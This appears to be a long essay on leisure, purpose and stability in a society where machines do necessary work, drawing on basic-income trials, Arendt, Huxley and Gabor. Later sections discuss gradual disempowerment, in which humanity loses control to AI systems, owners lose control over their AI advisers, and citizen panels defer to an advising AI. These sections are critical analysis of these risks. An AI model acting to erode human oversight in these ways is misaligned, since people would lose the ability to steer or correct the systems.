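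The second class was low-paid workers on short hours, who Michael thought presented "the true leisure problem". The little evidence he had suggested that such people used spare time to take another job. If they couldn't find one, he expected them to carry on as before, since they would lack the money, the motives and the knowledge to look for anything new. A father on a four-day week might work fewer hours than his children spent at school, which would strain the family. These workers would be surrounded by advertisers' pictures of glamorous leisure, and would live between the unemployed and a prosperous community they couldn't hope to join. Boredom might push them towards cheap new pastimes, but it might also turn into aggression.

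Michael was much more hopeful about his third class, professionals and skilled workers who would be well paid for short hours because their work was valuable but not rare enough to be needed 40 hours a week. They already liked learning. With money and access to new activities, they would teach, help with social services and make things by hand for neighbours who were tired of factory goods. The fourth class, overworked professionals and executives, would gain hardly any free time, though he was sure that the lucky few who got down to a 40-hour week would use their free time well.

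These groups differ in money, schooling, habits and security, so even if Michael was right about how each would behave, we couldn't tell which difference was responsible. The cause matters for a cybernetic society because a guaranteed income would remove much of the difference in money and security between low-paid and well-paid workers. If money was the main obstacle, that income would also solve most of Michael's leisure problem, but if habits were the obstacle, the problem could last for a generation or more. His one piece of evidence, that low-paid workers took second jobs, suggests that they were short of money.

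At the end of the report he looked twenty years ahead. Many people would work a few hours a day in public jobs that the government had protected from machines, and would have one long weekend after another. He said nobody had seriously described activities that could "engross most men and women most of their adult lives".

The challenge is fair, and the lists of games and crafts that philosophers have produced since don't fully meet it, because they describe what could engross somebody rather than most people. But the standard is very demanding, since few jobs keep most of their workers engrossed for forty years. A person can also move from one pursuit to another, as many do with jobs. It would be fairer to ask whether people in a cybernetic society would be engrossed as often as people are now.

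Michael thought every society needs a "logic" by which life makes sense to the people in it. He feared that if the new society's logic was inadequate, frustration and pointlessness might lead to "a war of desperation". People would seem to be fighting a foreign enemy, but they would really be trying to make the world safe for human beings by destroying most of its advanced technology.

He gave no evidence for this prediction, and it is hard to see how a war against a foreign country would be aimed at one's own machines. Still, his prediction shows why the share of people who thrive isn't the only thing that matters. In a country of 50 million where 80 per cent were doing well, 10 million people wouldn't be, and a small fraction of them could do a lot of damage.

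### Vacant time and snobbery

Michael assumed that shorter hours would mean more leisure. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1961) denied this in *Between Past and Future*. She defined leisure as time when people are free from the cares and activities that staying alive requires, and so can attend to the world and its culture. She distinguished it from vacant time, which is left over after work and sleep and is part of the same biological cycle. People fill vacant time with entertainment, which they use up as they use up bread. Arendt argued that people were getting more and more vacant time, but that this did not give them more leisure.

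Arendt expected a cybernetic society to make this problem worse, even though people who don't labour have no labour to recover from. She thought people would put the energy they no longer spent on toil into consumption, and that a society of consumers would consume its own culture, turning *Hamlet* into something as undemanding as a musical. She called it "a fatal mistake" to believe that education would eventually make such a society more cultured.

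Her distinction shows why counting free hours isn't enough. Of two men with six free hours a day, one may spend them restoring a church organ while the other watches whatever comes on next. But vacant time isn't necessarily aimless. Arendt's test for culture is whether it lasts, and a woman who coaches a girls' football team has plenty of purpose although she leaves nothing durable behind. The man restoring the organ probably watches television too, since a taste for entertainment doesn't stop anyone from looking after things that last.

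Arendt was also less snobbish than this summary suggests. Everyone needs entertainment, she wrote, and it is "sheer hypocrisy or social snobbery" to deny that the same things can amuse educated people and everyone else. She thought people who just enjoyed themselves threatened culture less than people who filled vacant time with "haphazard educational gadgets" to improve their social standing. The second group might have included some of Michael's well-paid, self-improving professionals.

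Several of Michael's assumptions were class prejudice. He supposed that low-paid workers lacked the motives for anything better than what they already did, although he mentioned in passing that some had voluntarily taken up adult education. He treated television and gossip as typical of unemployed people with little schooling, yet he expected people with more schooling to fill their days with both too, along with reading and perhaps some self-improvement. He also worried most about people whose "innate intelligence or training" wasn't of the highest, but raising children, growing vegetables and singing in a choir don't require exceptional intelligence. Retirement studies suggest that he had this partly backwards, because people often gain purpose when they leave hard physical jobs.

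He also made a prejudiced assumption about the roles of men and women. He expected some unemployed men to look after their children while their wives went out to work, and predicted that this would be "corrosive" for the whole family. But looking after children is one of the most purposeful things a man without a job could do.

Some of what he said about ordinary people was prejudice, but some of the obstacles he described are real. Hobbies cost money, and people who have never met a cellist are unlikely to take up the cello. Someone who has worked long hours since the age of 15 has had little chance to find out what else she likes. These obstacles come from people's circumstances, which can change.

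### Artists with a basic income

Ireland has tested what people who already have a vocation do when the state gives them money. A taskforce on how the arts could recover from the pandemic recommended a trial, and more than 9,000 people applied in spring 2022. Officials judged over 8,200 of them eligible. They picked 1,983 at random to receive €325 a week, and 978 others as a control group, who got €650 a year for filling in surveys. These group sizes come from a minister's answer in the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2024). The payments were due to last three years, until August 2025, but a new minister extended them to February 2026, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025).

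Because recipients were chosen at random, the trial is good evidence of what the money did for people like the applicants. But the applicants weren't typical of the country. Each had to supply two pieces of evidence that they were working or recently trained in the arts, such as income from their art or a review in the press. Failed grant applications also counted, so people could qualify without having succeeded, as long as they had been trying.

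In *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*, from the department that ran the scheme, Feldkircher and O’Donnell (2024) found that recipients spent almost 8 hours a week more on their creative practice than the control group. About 3.5 of those hours went on making work and more than 2 on research and experiment, with the rest mostly on training and administration. Recipients took only about one extra hour of leisure. In the previous six months, 79 per cent of recipients had completed new work, compared with 69 per cent of the control group, and recipients had finished 3.6 more pieces on average.

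Recipients reported about nine extra hours a week of art and leisure, but only 2.7 fewer hours of work outside the arts, and no clear change in sleep, housework, care, exercise or volunteering outside the arts. That leaves about six hours unexplained. They may have cut back slightly on several activities, or given up something the survey didn't cover, such as looking for jobs. Some may also have exaggerated how much they worked on their art, since they knew the scheme was meant to support that work.

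By October 2024 the gap had grown to 11 hours a week and 3.9 pieces of work, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025). This was partly because the control group was doing less. Recipients spent nearly 24 hours a week making work, while the control group spent 19, a figure that had been falling. The share of the control group who had done no arts work in six months rose from 6 to 13.5 per cent in two years, while among recipients it stayed at around 5 per cent. So the money seems to have kept some artists working who already had a purpose but would otherwise have lacked the means to pursue it.

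The payments also improved how people felt. After a year, recipients rated their lives more than half a point higher than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 10. After two years, 54 per cent had recently felt downhearted or depressed, compared with 75 per cent of the control group. The official estimate of the effect is smaller than this gap, at 15 percentage points, because the evaluators compared how much each group had changed since the first survey. That estimate may be too low, because participants answered the first survey in the month when the payments began, and some recipients may already have felt better after learning that they had won.

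The 54 per cent rate is still far above the 32 per cent recorded in the general population in 2023. Almost 30 per cent of recipients also couldn't afford two or more basic items, such as a warm coat or new clothes. If thriving means getting through a month without feeling downhearted, fewer than half of these people were thriving, although they had a vocation and a regular income. The invented figure of 90 per cent may be too high even for people who choose their own way of life.

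None of these results measures purpose directly. The hours and finished works are probably the best evidence, because someone who keeps finishing poems has aims that organise her time. A sociologist also interviewed more than 50 recipients about what had changed for them, and Social Justice Ireland's *Basic Income for Artists continues to have a positive impact* reports that the interviews supported the surveys. But people receiving the payments have some reason to speak well of them.

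The recipients were also still needed, at least by their customers. According to gov.ie's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million*, their income from art rose by more than €500 a month, while their income from other work fell by about €280. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether they would have kept making art if nobody had wanted to buy it from a human.

The government announced in October 2025 that it would make the scheme permanent. But the 2,000 artists chosen will receive €325 a week for only three years, and then a different 2,000 will take their place (Baker, *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts*, 2026). More than 10,000 applied in 2026. By 4 December officials had selected only 1,247, and they won't choose the rest until they have dealt with every appeal. Some successful applicants will have to wait until 2027 for the money, according to *Some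 artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026), and rejected applicants have called the process "maddening". The department hasn't yet published its final report on the pilot.

Ten thousand applicants is about one in every 500 people in Ireland. Commenting on the results in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026) point out that a larger scheme may persuade more people to become artists, which would change who receives the money and possibly how well it works. The earlier calculation can be extended to show what such an expansion could teach us. If a second 15 per cent of the population took up a life without necessary work and only 60 per cent of them thrived, the share of the population known to thrive would rise from 13.5 to 22.5 per cent, and the highest possible share would fall from 98.5 to 92.5 per cent. The range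 would be narrower even though the second group did worse than the first, and it would still be possible for a majority to thrive.

### Ordinary recipients in America and Germany

When Sam Altman announced in 2016 that he wanted to fund an American trial of free money, he asked almost the same question as this section. "Do people sit around and play video games, or do they create new things?" he said, according to CBS News. He also wanted to know whether recipients would be happy and fulfilled.

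The trial that followed, run by the research organisation OpenResearch, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in two states $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. The participants led much more ordinary lives than the Irish artists. Pathways to Work, an American government database of employment studies, records that 57 per cent of them were parents, 42 per cent had no job and 32 per cent had a disability.

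The results were less inspiring than Ireland's. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients earned about $2,000 a year less than the control group and didn't seem to make up for it with other productive activities. OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* reports that their leisure time increased most, with smaller increases in time spent on things like travel and managing their finances. They didn't move into better jobs. They rated their wellbeing higher than the control group did in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

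Ordinary people given money took time off and soon felt no better for it, whereas artists got to work. This is a fair point in favor of pessimism, but "leisure" can mean an afternoon at the park with a four-year-old as well as an afternoon of video games. For a parent with a disability and a tiring job, more rest may be the most sensible use of the money. Most of the artists also already had work they wanted to do in the extra hours, while few people who stack shelves for a living want to do more of it in their free time.

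The German trial is more encouraging. According to the broadcaster DW, over two million people applied and the organisers chose 122 at random to receive €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, with 1,580 others as a control group. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* says about 140,000 private donors paid for it. The first report, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025), found that recipients didn't withdraw from the labour market or significantly cut their hours. Their mental health and satisfaction with life improved, and they gave almost 8 per cent of the money to charity or to help family and friends. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (2025), by the same researchers, describes the gains in wellbeing as large and reports that recipients also felt more autonomy.

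So people don't need to be artists to benefit from a secure income. But 122 people is a small group. If half of them answered yes to a question, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a change that affected one recipient in twenty. And because most recipients who had jobs kept them, their wellbeing is evidence about work with extra security, but provides little evidence about life without work.

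The benefit to artists' mood grew between the first and second years while the benefit to low-income Americans faded, but vocation may not explain the difference, since the German recipients had no special vocation and gained too. The trials also differed in country, in how poor people were to begin with and in payment, which was €16,900 a year in Ireland, €14,400 in Germany and $12,000 in America. The headline results in America and Germany are about work, mood, satisfaction and autonomy, so neither gives a good answer to Altman's question about fulfilment.

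### What three years of money can't tell us

People behave differently when they know that their payments will end. The American payments came to $36,000. Spread over a working life of 40 years, that is $75 a month, and hardly anyone would give up a career for it. A recipient who left her job would also have to find another one in the fourth year and explain the gap in her employment.

Because the payments were temporary, the trials could be misleading in either direction. If a permanent income would lead people to drift, three years of payments would not show it, because recipients were still keeping track of the job market. But a permanent income might also let people start things that take ten years, such as training a good ear or restoring a wood, and few people would begin those knowing the payments would end after three.

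The payments were also too small for many people to live on, so most recipients still had to earn, and jobs were available to them. A cybernetic society would give people money but also take away the jobs, and no trial has tested the effect of taking them away.

A better trial would cover everyone in a randomly chosen town and guarantee them enough to live on for life. Paying 10,000 residents €20,000 each would cost €200 million a year. The trial would include people who would never apply for one, and it would show what happens when people's neighbours don't have to work for a living either. But it would not show how people live when their work is no longer needed, because the town's school would still need teachers and employers in the next town would still be hiring.

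### What could raise or lower the share

No trial has measured *u*, so we can only ask what would raise or lower it. Spending time with others is probably the best-supported way to raise it, because long free days did no harm in the free-time studies when people had company. If people no longer expected every adult to have a job, those without one would be less ashamed, but they might still have nothing to do.

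Reformers have liked education best as a remedy, but the evidence for it is thinner. Michael admitted that he only hoped most people could be educated for a cybernated world, and had no evidence that anyone could do it. He thought preparation for leisure had to begin in childhood, which would be difficult when parents and teachers had never lived that way themselves. Money alone doesn't seem to send many adults back to school. The American payments had no significant effect on whether people completed degrees, though younger recipients may have studied more. Irish artists spent only about half an hour more a week on training.

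Arendt's warning applies to some kinds of education more than others. Lessons in what a cultured person ought to admire might well produce the philistines she had in mind. But a boy who learns to lay a hedge or play the trumpet at ten can still do it with other people at forty, whether or not it improves his standing.

Passive entertainment is the most serious threat, because it takes so little effort to start and someone is always improving it. Arendt noted that the industry has to keep offering new goods, since audiences use up the old ones. A video service now works as a feedback loop, measuring what keeps each person watching and adjusting what it shows them to increase their hours of viewing. A choir, which nobody continually adjusts to suit each singer, has to compete with that even on a cold, wet evening.

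Isolation could also lower the share of people with meaningful lives. A guaranteed income would make clubs and outings affordable, but jobs bring people together without anyone needing the courage to invite others. Without jobs, shy people might lack the company that sociable people would arrange for themselves. We also can't assume that people freed from work would turn to their communities, because a year of basic income made no clear difference to how much Irish artists volunteered outside the arts.

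Lost status may be harder to replace than lost company. Michael imagined a small, almost separate society of experts who understood the machines and had trained from childhood as intensively as ballerinas. If a few thousand people still did work everyone knew was important, the rest could feel second-rate however comfortable they were. Making art wouldn't necessarily make up for this, because artists get some of their standing from being rare.

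The number of people who take up an activity can also change how rewarding it is. Suppose that everyone in a country reads ten new novels a year. If 1 per cent of the population write a novel each year, the average novel gets 1,000 readers. If 40 per cent do, it gets 25. Some people would be happy with 25 readers, especially if they were friends, but many would-be novelists want a larger audience. A life that suits today's novelists might therefore disappoint most of the people who copied it. Activities that need partners instead of an audience don't have this problem. A football match takes 22 players, who are much easier to find when everyone has free time during the week.

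## Who controls the system, and what keeps it stable

If a large minority of people grew restless, whoever ran a cybernetic society could try to change either their circumstances or the people themselves. One way to keep a society stable is to hold food, income and safety within limits and let people want and do what they like. They can then quarrel, change religion or vote the mayor out without anyone going hungry. The other way is to regulate wishes and conduct too, so that nobody wants anything that would disturb the system. Kaczynski predicted something like this, with an elite altering people until they were satisfied. Every society does a little of this through schools and advertising, but people can usually reject what they were taught.

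### What contented people can lack

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) takes the second method to its limit, in a society where almost everyone is content. The World State grows embryos in bottles and starves some of them of oxygen to suit them to simple jobs. Recorded voices teach sleeping children to like their own caste. Adults have plenty of sex and a pleasant drug called soma, but no families. Friends worry about anyone who sees too much of one lover.

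A survey would find good moods, high life satisfaction and probably a fair amount of felt purpose, because the recordings also teach that society needs everybody's work. That lesson is partly untrue. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, explains that the state could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours. When it tried this in Ireland, the only results were unrest and more demand for soma. So the Controllers shelve labour-saving inventions and keep a third of the population on the land, where producing food takes longer than in a factory.

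These people lack ties to anyone in particular, so nobody could need Ana, and only Ana, at his bedside. They also lack serious art and science. Mond bans a biology paper because it might lead readers to think life has a purpose beyond happiness. Someone who thinks only contentment matters won't count any of this as a loss.

One worry is that the World State can't find out whether it has made a mistake. People's satisfaction is normally some evidence of how well a society treats them, but the World State engineers its citizens to be satisfied. They would report the same contentment if it treated them much worse.

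Nobody chooses their upbringing, as a defender of the World State could point out, but a farmer's daughter can still meet a sailor and decide to go to sea. The World State tries to make such changes of mind impossible. When it fails, as it does with the writer Helmholtz Watson, it sends the person to an island. Mond admits that the most interesting people in the world live on these islands.

### Gabor's mature society

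Huxley invented the Irish experiment, so it isn't evidence that leisure causes unrest. But the physicist Dennis Gabor, who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for inventing holography, feared something similar. According to Kirkus Reviews (1972), his book *The Mature Society* (1972) describes a "classless, democratic, and uniformly rich" country whose population and national product stay constant. Gabor feared that total security would "create unbearable boredom and bring out the worst in Irrational Man".

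Gabor therefore wanted to deliberately preserve effort, and even some hardship. People would keep working for the good of their characters, whether or not anyone needed what they produced, and many more would work in services. According to Maddox's (1972) Spectator review, *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, Gabor thought nearly 30 per cent of the labour force would otherwise be unemployed. Many would have to retrain, and tycoons and public officials would move into schools.

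Some of these jobs would be worth doing even if Gabor was wrong about boredom, since children would benefit from smaller classes. But a teacher who suspected that the state had created her post to keep her out of trouble would be in much the same position as the farm workers in Huxley's novel, although in a democracy she could at least find out and object.

Gabor's evidence was that prosperity had brought rebellious students, absenteeism, drugs and violent crime. But nearly everyone in those societies still had to work for a living, so their troubles are little evidence of what total security would do. Maddox suggested that people might find the remaining inequalities more galling. Violent crime in the United States has roughly halved since the early 1990s while the country has grown much richer, which doesn't support Gabor either.

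Gabor also wanted to regulate people. Kirkus Reviews says he proposed testing their "Ethical Quotient" and using social engineering to weed out misfits, trouble-makers and "power addicts". Keeping domineering people away from the controls of an automatic society makes some sense, but whoever designed the test would have the same kind of power it was meant to guard against. The test could also weed out reformers, since an official in 1910 would probably have classed the suffragettes as trouble-makers.

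Gabor said that his proposed society would be stable but not stagnant, because people would understand what was happening to it and adjust whenever it went off course. To guide them, he relied on the computer models of the world that Jay Forrester and Dennis Meadows were building at MIT. Maddox thought these models were no better than their assumptions. He added that people would worry less if they believed managers could always prevent calamity, but that this was in "curious conflict" with Gabor's own view that people like to struggle, since better management would leave them less to struggle against.

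Gabor could answer that teaching a difficult class is a struggle but not a calamity, so good managers could prevent the calamities and leave the struggles. That works if people mainly want difficulty, as the studies of effort and free time suggest, but not for those who want other people's safety to depend on them. Maddox pointed out that such people already had an enormous task, helping poor countries out of poverty, which Gabor had set aside. A rich society doesn't need to invent hardships for its citizens while that task remains.

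### How aimless people could upset the system

Gabor's fear implies a feedback loop in which the system makes people secure, and security makes some of them aimless. Some of those people turn to crime, sabotage or extreme politics, which makes everyone less secure. Michael's "war of desperation" would be the most violent version of this loop.

The danger depends on how many people are aimless and how many of them become destructive. In a country of 10 million where 20 per cent are aimless and one in a thousand of them turns to sabotage, there are 2,000 saboteurs. If both rates double, there are 8,000. A system that could repair the damage done by 5,000 saboteurs would cope in the first case and break down in the second.

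After a breakdown, people would have plenty of necessary work, so fewer would be aimless. The unrest would fade and the system would recover, until security made people restless again. The society would swing between comfort and disorder, as a room swings between too hot and too cold when its thermostat overcorrects. But if its managers responded to unrest by taking away freedoms, people would have even less to do and decide, and each round of unrest could be worse than the last.

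There is little evidence that aimless people rebel. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects that people who lose their jobs or autonomy to AI may organise against a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose living depends on it. His precedents include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Both groups had the clear aim of protecting their livelihoods. A guaranteed income would remove much of that grievance, but not the grievance of losing a respected profession.

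People with nothing to do may become passive rather than rebel. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its only factory. They found far more resignation than revolt. The villagers had more free time than before, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in politics. So aimlessness could make a society more stable by making people easy to govern.

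### Stability that allows change

A society can also be stable and still let its people change it. In *Governing progress*, Bardin and Ferrari (2022) contrast this kind of stability with homeostasis, drawing on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. A homeostatic system may adjust itself in very complicated ways, but always to preserve the same equilibrium, as a body does when it keeps its temperature near 37 degrees. Simondon wrote of the perfect automaton that "it functions but does not become".

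Simondon preferred what he called metastability. Water can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing if nothing disturbs it, but a single ice crystal will start a freeze that spreads through all of it. A metastable society similarly looks settled but contains tensions from which new rules and goals can emerge. Simondon took part of this idea from Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of medicine who held that health includes the ability to adopt new norms. By this standard, a man who feels well only in one room at exactly 20 degrees isn't healthy, even if his pulse is steady.

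Simondon accepted that a society needs some automatic regulation to hold together. He thought a government should build on that regulation to invent new goals, and he believed Wiener treated good regulation as the goal itself. This is rather unfair to Wiener, who complained that Americans lacked "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. As Bardin and Ferrari acknowledge, he also didn't believe that free competition would regulate itself. People can change the goal of a regulated system, as they do when they set a thermostat to a new temperature, so Simondon's criticism applies only to a society in which nobody can change the goals.

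Bardin and Ferrari openly accept that under Simondon's politics, people who are free to invent new goals can invent terrible ones, and that no theory can protect them from this. That is a serious risk for people who would starve if the automatic kitchens closed. A constitution could make the food guarantee very hard to repeal and leave most other things open. *Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper on institutions that people and AI run together, lists procedures for changing the rules among the features such institutions need. But it warns that an unrestricted power to change rules tends to produce paradoxes and inconsistencies. For example, a majority could vote to abolish voting.

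### What dependence does to people

A person who can help change a set point can do something that the regulator won't cancel. She also has some protection if the system stops serving her. People who already depend on a single provider show why she might need that protection.

In the Gulf states, secure and undemanding public jobs kept many citizens content. Gabriel and colleagues report that in 2001 most of these countries employed over 60 per cent of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a public job became available.

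After the price of oil crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but those firms paid less than citizens were used to. When states cut subsidies on necessities and people protested, they often responded by restricting civic life and increasing repression. A wellbeing survey in 2010 would have shown that public employees were content, but it would not have measured how little they could do if the state cut their jobs or subsidies.

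Dependence doesn't explain all of this, because the Gulf states are monarchies whose citizens couldn't have voted their rulers out before the crash either. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. This suggests that people should secure control over the system before they depend on it.

Financially dependent spouses are in a similar position on a smaller scale. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study in which having their own income helped women leave unhappy marriages but didn't make satisfied women more likely to divorce. The danger of dependence often appears late. After a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because women have more often given up paid work to raise children.

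A citizen of a cybernetic society could leave it only by moving abroad, which would help only if another country let her in and ran things differently. But dependence is less dangerous when people have rights they can enforce. A wife who owns half the house is much safer than one who relies on her husband's generosity. Likewise, an income that a court will enforce is worth more than the same income from a ministry that can stop it next month.

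### Gradual disempowerment

If the state no longer needs people for anything, courts and elections may protect them less well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future in this way, even if no machine seizes power.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people control them in two ways. People control them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. A government that mistreats its people too badly, for example, may run short of taxes, soldiers and clerks. If AI replaces human workers, they argue, the implicit control disappears. Explicit control then weakens too, since people without wages have less to spend and officials have less reason to fear them. Losses in one area spread to others,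 as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws. Eventually people may be unable to affect what happens to them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could be very comfortable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A country could meet both conditions and still hold elections if its parliament could neither change what the machines did nor replace them.

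Important work might begin to drift away from what people want before machines can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that workers will probably first compete with teams of people and AI. If such teams are cheaper but their work reflects human values less well, this drift could happen while people are still nominally doing the work.

The argument is convincing that automation weakens workers' bargaining power. Striking train drivers can bring a city to a halt today, but they couldn't if the trains drove themselves. The claim that governments treat people well mainly because they need them is less certain. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom will never work again. But pensioners vote, and working people support pensions partly because they expect to need one themselves.

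Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people who see themselves losing influence will organise, strike and pass laws. His examples include the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also argues that countries as different as China and EU members will not all follow the same path.

This is a good reason to doubt that the loss would be smooth or inevitable, but the screenwriters had power because studios needed scripts. Jedlička's reply is strongest while people still have labour to withhold. After that, resistance would depend on votes and courts, and on whether whoever controls the machines is willing to obey them.

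Much therefore depends on acting early. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. This tax could fund a guaranteed income. But it would also make the state depend on machines for its revenue, much as the Gulf states depend on oil, so citizens would need more than a guaranteed income. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening democratic institutions.

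People would also have to keep the skills to run the system, just as the district with automatic kitchens would need people who could still cook. A parliament would have little control over a power grid that nobody in the country understood. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that when firms replace junior staff with AI, they stop producing the experts they will later need.

### Whether capital would decide who matters

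Some writers on AI expect the power that workers lose to pass to the owners of capital (factories, data centres and the money to buy them). At present, great achievements are surprisingly hard to buy. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the American War Department to build an aeroplane, but the Wright brothers, who paid for theirs with profits from their bicycle business, flew first. The rich struggle to identify talented people, and many of those people won't work on someone else's idea. If AI could match the best human talent, anyone with enough money could buy as many copies of it as they wanted, and all of them would work on the buyer's idea.

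A gifted person without money would then have few ways to compete. Founding a company or making a discovery would no longer give outsiders influence, though politics might still do so for a few. Wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states have done the most to level wealth, and a stable society would prevent all four. So whoever was rich when machines took over might keep their position permanently. Everyone else could be comfortable but would have no hope of changing anything beyond their own circle.

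That aimlessness would mostly affect ambitious people, such as a young woman who wants to change how her country treats prisoners and might need to outbid a billionaire to do it. Someone who wants to sing well or look after her father doesn't have that problem.

The conclusion that the rich would stay on top is doubtful. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that landowners held most of the capital and still lost power to industrialists, because land stopped being the most important asset. Owners also need somebody to enforce their property rights. If a government or an AI system controlled all the force in a country, shares would be worth only what that government or system allowed. An owner who relied on AI advisers to manage everything might also have very little control over what the advisers did.

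Families also change places in the ranking of wealth. Suppose that capital earns 5 per cent a year. One family spends 4 per cent of its wealth each year, so its wealth grows by 1 per cent. Another has a tenth as much but spends only 1 per cent, so its wealth grows by 4 per cent. The second family overtakes the first after about 79 years. This wouldn't help people who owned nothing, because they would have no wealth to grow.

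These replies suggest that today's rich might lose their influence too, but none shows that ordinary people would keep any. Giving everyone a share in the machines would help, especially if the share came with a vote as well as a dividend. A dividend would only give its owner money to spend, while a vote would let her help decide what the machines do, such as whether they build cycle paths. If she couldn't sell the vote, she would also keep it through a bad year.

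### Governing as work

If people kept control of the set points, using that control could give them something to do. The work would be hard to hand over to a machine. It might predict a policy's effects better than any committee, but if it also chose the policy, people would no longer be governing themselves. Governing is like keeping a promise or fasting on Yom Kippur in that people have to do it themselves.

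*Self-governing systems* gives the small example of an AI that manages the energy in a shared office. The AI might turn off the lights and heating to save electricity, while the people working there want to be warm and able to see. Somebody has to decide how much electricity their comfort is worth, and no measurement can settle that because it depends on what the people in the office care about.

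Very few people could take part in national government. In a country with 40 million adults, an assembly of 500 people chosen by lot each year would include 25,000 people over 50 years, or one adult in 1,600. Local government could include far more. If every district of 10,000 adults had ten panels of 20 members to set targets for such things as food, transport and schools, 2 per cent of adults, or 800,000 people across the country, would be serving at any time. With yearly turnover, each adult would serve once in 50 years on average.

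Athens chose a council of 500 by lot every year from perhaps 30,000 male citizens. No one could serve more than twice, so a large share of these citizens must have taken a turn. They could spare the time partly because slaves did much of the work, as machines would in a cybernetic society.

Checking the system could employ more people than setting its targets. Meters drift, and a regulator acting on a faulty reading will do the wrong thing. Another 300 people in each district could taste the food, test the water and ask neighbours whether anyone had stopped leaving home. If the town used Ines's lichen notebooks to check its air sensors, people would have a reason to read them. Together with the panels, these checkers would make up 5 per cent of adults at any one time, or 2 million people.

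Including everyone at once would be much harder. If all 10,000 adults in a district joined a panel, each panel would have 1,000 members, and each member could speak for only about seven seconds in a two-hour meeting. They could split into smaller groups, but there might not be enough decisions for every group.

Taking part might still be worthwhile for many people, because the total amount of influence can grow. RadicalxChange's *Between Abundance and Scarcity* argues that no one fully controls a state, since dictators and voters alike act on imperfect information. Governments therefore do many things nobody intended, and citizens who notice and correct these can gain control without taking it from anyone else. This applies well when a bus skips the hospital by mistake, but not when half the district wants a quiet park and the other half wants a racetrack.

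Citizens' panels face two serious practical problems. The first is that many people dislike meetings, and organisers of citizens' assemblies today usually find that most of those they invite decline. Some might accept if they had more free time, but an unwilling member is unlikely to find much purpose in serving. The second is that organisations tend to fall under the control of a few insiders, however democratically they begin. The sociologist Robert Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, and *Self-governing systems* lists it among the threats to such institutions. Choosing members by lot makes it harder for the same people to stay in charge, but a panel of amateurs that changes every year might defer to the AI that advises it, because the AI would have been there longer than any member.

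A panel could test whether it was really in control by occasionally rejecting the system's advice on something minor, such as the menu in the automatic kitchens, and seeing whether the menu changed.
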